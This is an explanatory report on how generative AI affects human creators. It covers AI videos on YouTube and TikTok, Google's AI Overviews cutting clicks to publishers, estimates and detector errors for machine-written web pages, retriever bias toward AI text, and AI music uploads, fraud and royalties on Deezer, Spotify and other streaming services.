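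The removals also left large networks in place. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated group of channels that used artificial news presenters, invented headlines and machine-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. The group's views equalled about 40% of the total for the 16 channels that Kapwing had reported gone two months earlier.

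TikTok may have more AI content than YouTube. In May 2026, Kapwing classed 294 of the first 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account (59%) as AI slop. The Next Web compares this with 21% on YouTube, but the YouTube count was seven months older, and the TikTok count included low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices. In a separate Kapwing sample of 10,742 TikTok videos, AI slop made up 57% of children's videos and 35% of science and education videos, but less than 2% of fitness, music and fashion videos. A platform-wide average is therefore a poor guide to the competition any one creator faces.

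### What human creators may have lost

Search Engine Journal points out that nobody has published platform-wide data linking AI videos to lower income for human creators on YouTube. It cites a survey of 3,000 creators in which 34% named the algorithm and the difficulty of being discovered among their main daily challenges, but the survey did not cover whether AI was the cause.

Jim Louderback, who edits a newsletter about the creator economy, has worked out what could happen if AI clips took a large share of viewing. He assumes that 75% of YouTube's views go to creators who can earn a share of the advertising revenue, and that these creators receive about $41 of every $100 advertisers spend on videos. If 30% of views moved to AI clips that earn nothing for their makers, the creators' part would fall by more than a quarter, to about $29, and YouTube would keep the difference. A rule against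 paying for slop would therefore make slop more profitable for YouTube. The 30% is Louderback's upper guess for the end of the decade. He also assumes that advertisers would pay as much to appear beside AI clips, which YouTube has reason to doubt because they may not want their products next to slop.

Measures against AI clips can also hurt human creators. Many people have long made videos without appearing on camera, such as narrated histories or recordings of someone's hands repairing a watch. Constantin reports complaints from these "faceless" creators that YouTube now favours videos with a visible host and penalises their entirely human-made work. They may be right, because a narrator over still pictures resembles the templated videos that YouTube is trying to discourage. But no one has measured how many human channels have lost viewers because of these measures, and creators can rarely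 tell whether a filter, a competitor or a change in taste shrank their audience.

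## AI summaries and machine-written text in search

People who publish on their own websites get many of their readers from search engines. A visit can bring in advertising money, a subscription or a regular reader. Generative AI could reduce those visits in three ways. The search engine can answer a question itself, so fewer people open the pages behind the answer. Machine-written pages can displace human-written pages in the results. The ranking software can favour machine-written text over human text with the same meaning. Randomised experiments show that AI answers reduce clicks. Researchers know less about how many human-written pages are displaced, and most evidence of a ranking preference comes from laboratory tests rather than working search engines.

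### Fewer clicks when Google answers the question

In 2024, Google began placing short machine-written answers called "AI Overviews" on many of its results pages. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes them using web pages that support the answer as well as what it learned in training. Google says it shows one when its systems have high confidence in the answer and predict that it will add something to the usual results, but it does not publish the exact criteria.

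Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, which an app recorded with their consent. They made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew ran the same searches again in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session, which Pew defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds, after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

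These figures cannot show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches beginning with a question word produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "when do the clocks go back" may read the date on the results page and leave even without a summary, while someone who types the name of their bank almost always clicks. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade site PPC Land.

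Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later tested part of this objection in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They used the same records and controlled for the length of the search, whether it was a question, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. People were still less likely to click when a summary appeared. For the simplest searches, the odds of a click were about half as high, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, since two searches with the same grammar can still have very different purposes.

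### A randomised test of AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw the summaries. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer, and a browser extension recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

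In the revised version of the paper, as PPC Land describes it, about 41% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked 0.37 outside links per search, about 40% fewer than the 0.62 clicked by people whose summary the extension had hidden. People clicked no outside links on 73% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. On searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the groups were comparable and that the summaries caused the difference.

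The loss across all searches is smaller because only 41% of them showed a summary. Each summary removed about 0.25 clicks on average, which is about 0.10 clicks per search across all searches. Without summaries, people would have made about 0.63 clicks per search, so Google sent websites roughly 16% fewer visits from ordinary results. If Google showed summaries on 80% of searches and each had the same effect, the loss would be about 32%.

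Almost all of that loss came from searches where the summary appeared above every other result, and the highest-ranked pages lost the most clicks. Searches for information lost 0.26 clicks each, while searches for a particular site or for something to buy showed no clear effect, though there were fewer of them. The summaries are therefore a bigger problem for an unknown food writer whom people could discover only by asking how long to rest a pie crust than for one they look up by name, who may lose little.

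Google says the clicks people still make are "higher-quality", but the experiment found no sign of this. With or without summaries, people who clicked were about equally likely to go back to the results or leave within ten seconds, and they spent similar amounts of time on the page. They also gave similar ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. A five-point rating after two weeks might miss small time savings, so this does not prove the summaries are useless. Agarwal and Sen studied only paid volunteers on computers, so the effect on phones may differ.

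Publishers regain few of the lost visits by being cited in a summary. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries received about 8% of all clicks. They add that letting publishers withdraw their pages from the summaries, as the British competition regulator has proposed, would not by itself bring the visits back. A summary written from other pages could still appear above the results.

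Another 295 participants got Google's AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a conversation. Those who kept using it made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the group that saw Google as usual, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many people in this group removed the extension or found ways around it, so these figures are only suggestive.

A second team, Wang, Gleason and others, has since reached the same main conclusion. Lazuk (2026) discusses their August paper in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. According to its title, the paper presents experimental evidence that AI in search reduces visits to publishers "Without Improving User Experience".

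### What individual publishers have lost

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. As Agarwal and Sen explain, it compares English articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers presumably did not get the summaries. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that visits to Wikipedia from search fell by about 5%, but adds that Google disputes the measure of visits.

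The 5% figure probably understates the effect where a summary appeared, because it also covers searches that did not produce one. Wikipedia is also unusual because it is among the sources AI summaries cite most often. Another study found that engagement on Reddit rose. The Wikipedia paper suggests this may be because the summaries have cited Reddit so often since Reddit agreed to share data with Google.

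Publishers report much larger losses. In November, Southern (2026) reported in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* that Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, said its visits from Google's ordinary results had fallen by about 37%. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025. The 89% figure is a worst case from a company that wants the regulator to act. Neither figure separates the effect of summaries from changes in Google's ranking or in what people search for.

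Some of the best-known losses of search traffic also began before the summaries. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21% of its staff. The first two years of that period came before AI Overviews. The same article cites an analysis in which up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of searches ended that way even when the extension hid the summaries.

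### How much of the web is machine-written

Machine-written pages could crowd out human ones even if Google stopped showing summaries. Estimates of how many pages are machine-written vary, partly because some studies count all pages and others count only new ones. The share of AI text is lower among all pages than among new ones because old pages can stay online for decades.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful estimate for all pages, using a sample of 5.1 million from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies much of the web about once a month. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew's Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but only its English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied English pages that the Internet Archive had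 recently saved for the first time.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, by mid-2025 | about 35% |

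All these figures include text that people wrote and then revised with AI, so they overstate the share that machines wrote from scratch. The 35% from Bestvater and colleagues is also uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and dated pages may not be typical.

### How detector errors change the estimates

Researchers cannot ask millions of authors whether they used AI, so they rely on software that looks for patterns typical of language models. This software misses some machine-written text and wrongly flags some human writing. Visokay and colleagues found that their main detector caught roughly 72.5% of machine-written English text and wrongly flagged roughly 4.5% of human-written English text. At those rates, if 250 pages out of 1,000 were machine-written, the detector would catch about 181 of them and wrongly flag about 34 human pages.

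- Machine-written pages that it flags: 250 × 0.725 = 181
- Human pages that it flags: 750 × 0.045 = 34

The detector flags 215 pages, or 21.5%, although the true share is 25%. Researchers who know the two error rates can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, (21.5 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5) gives 25%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version, with two detectors for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measure false alarms on pages from before 2022, assuming people wrote almost all of them. They measure how much machine-written text the detectors miss on collections where they know which text that is.

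The correction matters most where the detector is weak. Among pages that mix English with another language, the main detector flagged 28.5% of the early ones, nearly all of which were presumably written by people. In tests on pages with no English, it caught only about 36% of machine-written text, so the 17% estimate for those pages is less certain than the one for English.

Bestvater and colleagues found 10% where Visokay and colleagues found 33%, and detector errors alone do not explain the gap. Both teams used the same open detector, made by the company Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share it flagged without correcting it. At their cut-off, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72.5% of machine-written pages, the corrected figure would be about 13%. A stricter cut-off may miss more machine-written pages than this assumes, and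 Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. But Pew Research Center also tried Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged a similar share of pages. The true figure for English pages may therefore be well below 33%, though it is probably above 10%.

New models could also cause detectors to miss machine-written text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judges whole websites from 15 pages each, so that mistakes about single pages tend to cancel out. In tests, it wrongly labelled 0.12% of human-written sites as machine-written and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. In September 2026, however, it missed all 67 sites in a test of a new version of Wix's AI website builder. Pangram's commercial detector recognised the new text, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open one. He and Govindan therefore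 treat their counts of machine-written sites as lower bounds.

### Does it reach the top of the results?

AI-written pages, like songs in a music catalogue, can draw readers away from other work only if people see them. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least-linked group, which includes a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. The two least-linked groups accounted for about 79% of the growth in AI text since late 2021. Someone who browsed by following links would therefore see less AI text than the overall figure of 24% suggests.

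Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to article titles and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites with enough English prose to classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 44% of the searches. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

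These positions describe only sites that reached the top 20. Bing may have kept out many other machine-written sites, and the comparison cannot show how many. Answers to how-to questions are also easy to mass-produce, so the results probably overstate the share of machine-written sites in searches generally. He and Govindan did not test Google.

The study found a group of 18 machine-written sites that sent their advertising income to the same account and held over 290,000 posts between them. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of an invented author. About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023. Some had changed owners or purpose. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies and later became a blog on subjects from weather to tattoos. An old address may keep links and a reputation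 that help new pages rank.

Human writers probably face the most competition from AI on practical questions that many people ask. A travel writer with an unusual itinerary has fewer such rivals. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. They found no significant link between the spread of AI text and factual errors or a more uniform writing style, although most Americans in their survey expected both. Their evidence comes from comparing months, so other changes on the web could have affected the results.

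### How a search system can prefer machine-written text

Older search programs mainly compare the words in a query with the words on a page. A neural retriever uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The retriever then scores each page by comparing the page's list with the query's.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. A query about sharpening a kitchen knife becomes (0.6, 0.8). A cook's own explanation becomes (0.28, 0.96), and a machine's rewrite of it, with the same advice, becomes (0.8, 0.6). The program multiplies the first numbers together, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results:

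- Cook: (0.6 × 0.28) + (0.8 × 0.96) = 0.936
- Rewrite: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.960

The rewrite ranks higher. Real systems represent each text with hundreds of numbers that reflect style as well as meaning, so rewording a page can raise or lower its rank even if the advice stays the same.

In 2024, Dai and colleagues gave retrievers human-written passages and versions with similar meaning from a language model. The neural retrievers tended to rank the machine versions higher, a preference researchers call "source bias". According to He and Govindan, other researchers did not find the same preference in retrievers that match words.

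*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offers the explanation that neural retrievers, which are built on language models, wrongly score predictable text as more relevant. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model typically gives each next word a 1 in 4 chance, the perplexity is 4, and at 1 in 50 it is 50. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to choose likely words.

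To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite the same documents at different settings of "temperature", which controls how often it picks unlikely words. The rewrites kept roughly the same meaning but differed in perplexity, and the more predictable ones tended to score higher. The researchers propose a correction that estimates how much low perplexity adds to each score and subtracts it. Others have instead tried to train language models to write passages that do not get this advantage.

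Later work confirms that the bias can occur but disputes this explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the preference depends on the examples used to train the retriever. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and passages, consistently produced a preference for machine-written text. Training on NQ320K produced a preference for human text, and training on SciFact had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not predict which texts the retrievers preferred.

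*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests how training could bias retrievers toward machine-written text. Retrievers learn from passages marked as relevant to a question. If those passages also tend to be tidier than the others, for example, the retriever may learn to rank tidy text higher, and machine-written text is usually very tidy. A company could then reduce the bias by choosing its training examples more carefully, without having to detect AI text.

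These experiments test retrievers alone, while a search engine also uses links, clicks and many other signals. Human and machine sites had similar positions in Bing's results, which gives no sign of a large advantage for machine-written text, but Bing's other signals could have offset a bias towards it.

### When a language model makes the choice

Language models increasingly choose things for people, such as products to buy or papers to read. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, later published in PNAS), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether such models treat human writing fairly. They had models choose between items described by people and items described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the machine-described items, both for products and for scientific papers.

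The researchers also collected people's choices for comparison, because the machine descriptions might simply be clearer. They concluded that the models' preference could become a form of discrimination "against humans in general" if AI agents made economic decisions. A published exchange with critics later covered their choice of datasets and human judges.

The study's original subtitle said that language models favour "Their Own Generated Content", but a reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text over text from other models. Models seem to favour machine-written descriptions in general. A seller could therefore benefit from using AI to write descriptions without knowing which model a customer's agent runs on.

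This bias would affect a potter who sells mugs online differently than a flood of machine-made mugs would. The potter could have a model rewrite the product description and still make the mugs by hand. A poet or an essayist could not do the same, because the text is what they make.

The effect on real purchases is uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and an agent buying a mug would normally also see its price, photographs and reviews, any of which could outweigh the wording.

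## AI music on Deezer and the shared royalty pool

Music services have a financial reason to count AI songs carefully, because they pay musicians from a shared pool according to how often people play each song. Deezer, a streaming company in Paris, publishes the most detailed figures. Since January 2025, it has used software to find songs made entirely by a music generator such as Suno or Udio. It calls songs that people made with some help from AI "AI-assisted" and does not usually tag them.

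### From 10,000 AI tracks a day to 90,000

The number of fully AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer each day rose ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026. The figures below come from Deezer (2025) and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), except those for January 2026, which come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

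| | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, so AI tracks added to human uploads without visibly replacing them. This is only weak evidence that musicians have not given up, because the figures are rounded, the "other" tracks include AI-assisted ones, and newcomers could have replaced musicians who became discouraged.

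Growth may have paused since June. In October, Wendel (2026), who writes Deezer's press releases, still gave a figure of nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Wendel also reported that Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. The daily counts add up to less, since Deezer tagged 13.4 million in 2025 and even 90,000 a day from the start of 2026 would bring the total to only about 35 million. The software probably also found tracks already in the catalogue.

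### Why few people on Deezer hear them

AI tracks got about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in November 2025 and between 1% and 3% by April 2026. People often compare this with AI's share of uploads, but the comparison is weak evidence that listeners do not want AI music, because all uploads are new, while streams include decades of older songs. For example, if songs less than two years old get 20% of streams and nearly all AI tracks are that recent, a 2% share of all streams would be about 10% of the listening to recent music.

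Deezer also excludes every AI track it detects from its automatic recommendations and the playlists its staff compile, though people can still find these tracks by searching or following a link. Deezer attributes AI music's low share of streams to this exclusion. Because the share depends on the exclusion as well as on listeners' tastes, it cannot show that listeners reject AI songs.

The filter has a clear advantage for new musicians because the AI tracks it detects don't take test showings away from other new songs.

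AI songs reach people on services with weaker filters. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that about 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none.

Having one track is a low threshold, though. If one in every 1,000 songs in people's playlists were AI-generated and each person had 850 songs, about 57% of people would have at least one by chance. AI music could therefore be a tiny part of what these people play.

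### Detecting traces that people cannot hear

Music generators leave small irregularities in their audio that rarely occur in recorded music. People usually can't hear them, but software can detect them. Each generator leaves its own pattern, so Deezer can often tell which one made a song.

Deezer puts the software's accuracy at 99.8%. It misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones. In June 2026, with about 90,000 tracks of each kind arriving a day, this would mean:

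- **Missed AI tracks:** 90,000 × 0.002 = 180 a day, or about 66,000 a year.
- **Human tracks wrongly flagged:** fewer than 90,000 × 0.0001 = 9 a day, or about 3,300 a year.

These numbers are low for a detector. If its music detector were wrong as often as the main text detector in Visokay and colleagues' study of the web, Deezer would remove about 4,000 human-made tracks a day from its recommendations.

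The rates come from Deezer and probably describe generators it already has examples of. The software might miss tracks from a new generator, as a text detector missed text from a new version of one website builder. Nobody would notice straight away, because missed tracks do not appear in the counts.

Deezer puts the visible label on a whole album if the software flags any track on it, a policy it says reduces wrong classifications. If a singer put one generated interlude on an album of ten recorded songs, Deezer would label the whole album but remove only the interlude from its recommendations.

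Deezer has sold its detection software to other companies since January 2026, so it has an interest in reporting that AI music is common and that its detector is accurate. Music Business Worldwide names Sacem, the French royalty society, as the first customer. But Apple, which uses its own detector, reports a similar share of AI music. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that Apple Music's Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service received were "100% AI". Deezer's figure that month was 44%.

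### How extra streams lower everyone's pay

Streaming services traditionally divide their royalties pro rata, meaning in proportion to streams:

a track's pay = pool × (the track's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a service has a monthly royalty pool of $100,000 and 10 million streams a month, so each stream earns one cent. A folk singer with 50,000 streams gets $500. AI music could add or move a million streams in three ways.

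- **Fake streams.** Someone uploads generated songs and programs a network of accounts to play them a million times. The total rises to 11 million, and the singer gets $100,000 × (50,000 ÷ 11,000,000), or about $455. The fraudster gets about $9,091.
- **Extra listening.** Real people play AI songs a million times on top of their usual music. The singer again gets about $455, unless the AI songs attract new subscribers. The pool would have to grow to $110,000 to restore the singer's $500.
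- **Replacement.** People play AI songs instead of human-made ones a million times. The total stays at 10 million, and a singer who keeps all 50,000 streams still gets $500. Human musicians as a group lose $10,000, all of it from the people whose songs listeners stopped playing.

Fake streams and extra listening reduce every musician's royalties by the same percentage, including those whose audience has not changed. When listeners replace human-made music with AI music, some musicians lose much more than others. A composer of quiet piano music for studying would probably lose more than a singer whose fans buy concert tickets.

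Services adjust the basic formula. Deezer, for example, says its payment model better rewards the music fans value most. The basic arithmetic is the same for any shared pool, including the one Amazon uses to pay authors for books its subscribers borrow.

### Most streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fake

In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and Deezer excludes 85% of those as fraudulent, the rest make up about 0.3% of all streams. AI tracks then receive roughly 30 cents of every $100 in the royalty pool, instead of the $2 they would receive if Deezer paid for every stream.

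These figures also suggest that most fake streams go to tracks that aren't AI-generated. Even if AI tracks got 3% of all streams, the fake 85% of those would be about 2.6% of all streams, less than a third of the 8% that Deezer finds fraudulent.

AI probably still makes fraud easier, because generators make it affordable to spread fake plays across many songs. A million plays of one song by an unknown artist would look suspicious, while ten plays each of 100,000 songs would be harder to notice. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* describes another way to exploit the payment rules, in which uploaders make tracks just over 30 seconds long so that a very short play still earns a royalty.

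Deezer concludes that the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud. The 85% figure does not establish this, because it is a share of streams, not of uploaders. Deezer also reports that most of the AI tracks it receives are never streamed, so they earn nothing. Many of these may come from hobbyists or from people hoping for a hit.

Deezer's filter, which keeps AI tracks out of recommendations, also raises the percentage of their streams that are fake. Suppose AI tracks get 17 fake streams and 3 genuine ones, so 85% are fake. If Deezer recommended the tracks and people played them 30 more times, the fake share would fall to 34%, although the number of fake streams would be the same.

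In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks that people use for fraud and those that nobody has played for at least six months. The deletions should barely change musicians' pay, since Deezer already withheld money for fake streams and unplayed tracks earn nothing. They would save storage, as Deezer had already begun to do in April when it stopped keeping high-quality copies of AI tracks.

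The rule on unplayed tracks could be harsh on honest uploaders. Deezer doesn't recommend their songs, so a song may go six months without a play just because nobody knew to search for it. A human musician whose song the software wrongly flagged would face the same problem unless they noticed and complained.

The loss to musicians on Deezer is therefore small for now. Deezer's press releases also quote a much more alarming forecast from a study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study, which Deezer took part in, estimates that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues are at risk by 2028, which could amount to €4 billion. Deezer's own figures can't confirm or refute this, because the forecast covers the whole industry and a period when more listeners may have chosen AI music.

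### Spotify labels the artist, not the song

Spotify, the largest streaming service, started from a different principle when it announced its AI policies in September 2025, writing that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it". It said it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months and would stop recommending uploaders who used tricks such as mass uploads and duplicates. These measures cover much AI music, but also spam that people make by other means.

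Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that seem to present an AI-generated character as a real person. By default, it no longer recommends music from these profiles, though it can still do so to listeners who follow them. The badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made.

Spotify's rule leads to very different results from Deezer's. If someone generates songs with AI and uploads them under their own name and photograph, Deezer would exclude them from its recommendations, while Spotify could recommend them. If a singer records their own songs but uses an invented name and a realistic AI-generated face, Deezer could recommend the songs and Spotify probably would not.

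Spotify is also starting with profiles that have reached a certain audience size, so the badge should catch popular invented bands but miss thousands of tiny profiles with a few plays each. Those profiles only have to get past the spam filter. According to Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026), some people still complain that AI music regularly shows up in their weekly recommendations.

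Tubefilter also cites SlopTracker, a group that claims 49 AI uploaders have taken about $2.5 million from real musicians. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, so even if this all happened in one year, it would be 0.025% of payments. But the estimate covers only those 49 accounts, and Spotify has announced how much spam it deleted, not what share of streams goes to AI music.

Spotify may soon earn money from AI music through a tool for making AI covers and remixes. It plans to launch the tool in early 2027 for perhaps $4 to $5 a month, according to a Financial Times report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

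Other services use different combinations of labels, exclusion and refusal to pay. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* describes the policies of Tidal and Qobuz, and 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to 'keep music fair'* describes Apple's.

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Its own detector | No recommendations; no pay for fake streams; deletion of fraudulent and unplayed tracks |
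| Spotify | Artists' declarations and a review of profiles | No recommendations by default for "AI Personas"; other AI music can earn and spread |
| Apple Music | Declarations by labels and distributors, with its own detector as a check | Removal of AI songs whose plays are mostly manipulated |
| Tidal | Its own identification | No royalties for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Qobuz | Its own detector | Removal of tracks that impersonate artists or manipulate streams |

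Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, went furthest and banned AI-generated music in early 2026, according to DIGIT.

Apple also tries to make fraud unprofitable by fining those responsible for manipulated streams, and it doubled the penalty for extreme cases in February 2026. Schusser said that the penalty had reduced fraud by 60% over time. Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025 and returned the money to the pool. It puts manipulation at less than 0.5% of its streams. Deezer's figure is 8%, but the two companies may define or detect manipulation differently.

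### AI songs that reached the charts

Some AI songs have found large audiences. The Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025, had more than 850,000 monthly listeners there, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper from Duke University. In July, its creator admitted that the band was wholly AI-generated. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that the creators had circulated AI-generated photographs of the band's supposed members. People could count as monthly listeners after playing one song, and many may have listened out of curiosity once the story broke.

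Xania Monet is a singer whom the poet Talisha Jones created with AI. *AI music is charting weekly as Billboard claims trend is "quickly accelerating"* reports that one of Monet's songs entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30 in autumn 2025. That chart measures radio play, so stations had chosen to play the song. Billboard counted at least six AI or AI-assisted artists that had entered its charts within a few months.

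AI-generated music had bigger successes in 2026. In April, a computer-generated track topped the iTunes charts in the United States, Britain, France, Canada and New Zealand, according to TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads*. Those charts count purchases, which few people still make, so a small group of buyers can push a song to the top. The Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, is harder to enter, but Fenix Flexin's AI-generated "Rubberz" made it, according to Stereogum.

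A producer in Australia made the longest-lasting hit, a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. It spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), reached number two on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May, and was still fourth in late August, according to *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026). Some of its appeal surely came from Madonna's song, which people already knew.

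ARIA then barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, starting at the end of August. A track now qualifies only if people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the main instruments. According to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026), a track with a human lead singer and AI backing vocals could still qualify. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said that rewarding "unlicensed AI output" would undercut the recorded music ARIA exists to represent.

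A month earlier, Universal, Sony, Warner and several smaller companies had proposed similar rules for charts worldwide. These companies own much of the human-made music that AI songs compete with. Such rules also make the charts less useful as evidence of what people play, because AI songs could disappear from the Australian charts under ARIA's rule even if Australians still played them.

### What the blind test can show

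Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and were asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% failed, and has since said in press releases that 97% "couldn't tell the difference" between AI-generated and human-made music.

The 3% of participants who passed apparently had to identify all three songs correctly, so the result doesn't mean that only 3% of people can recognise AI music. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would pass 12.5% of the time. The participants did worse than that, which suggests that something about the songs misled them or that they tended to give the same answer every time.

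The second explanation is enough to account for the result. Suppose people hear no difference and call any song human-made 80% of the time. Their chance of labeling both AI songs and the human song correctly is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3%.

So the test is good evidence that most people could not reliably sort these three songs. It provides little evidence about AI music in general, because two convincing AI songs would produce the same result even if most others were easy to recognise. It also did not measure whether people liked the songs or would play them again.

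Other answers in the survey suggest that knowing a song's origin matters to many people. In 2025, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. In the second survey, published in November 2026, Wendel reports that the share who would listen out of curiosity had fallen to 61%. The share who wanted to filter out AI music also fell, from 45% to 41%, so attitudes did not simply become more negative.

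Deezer has an interest in these answers because it advertises its labels and filter. Many respondents may also not know when they are playing AI music.

### Do audiences have a natural limit?

Peter Woodbridge and John O'Hare, who wrote *Dream Machine*, a book on the creative economy, suggest that AI content may have hit a "slop ceiling", a limit on how much of it audiences will consume. They cite figures, reported in Fast Company Middle East's *Our interest in AI slop is hitting a ceiling*, that AI content accounts for 44% of uploads on some platforms but 1% to 3% of streams. These figures match Deezer's for April 2026. Woodbridge doubts that the gap shows listeners rejecting AI songs and attributes it more to recommendation systems and fan communities.

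Apple's figures are better evidence that listeners' interest in AI music is limited. AI music gets less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music, and the measures that 9to5Mac lists do not include a ban on recommending it. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, takes the figures as a sign that AI songs are not winning over listeners, because fans fall in love with artists and not just with songs. Deezer's share is similar, at roughly 0.15% to 0.45% excluding fake streams.

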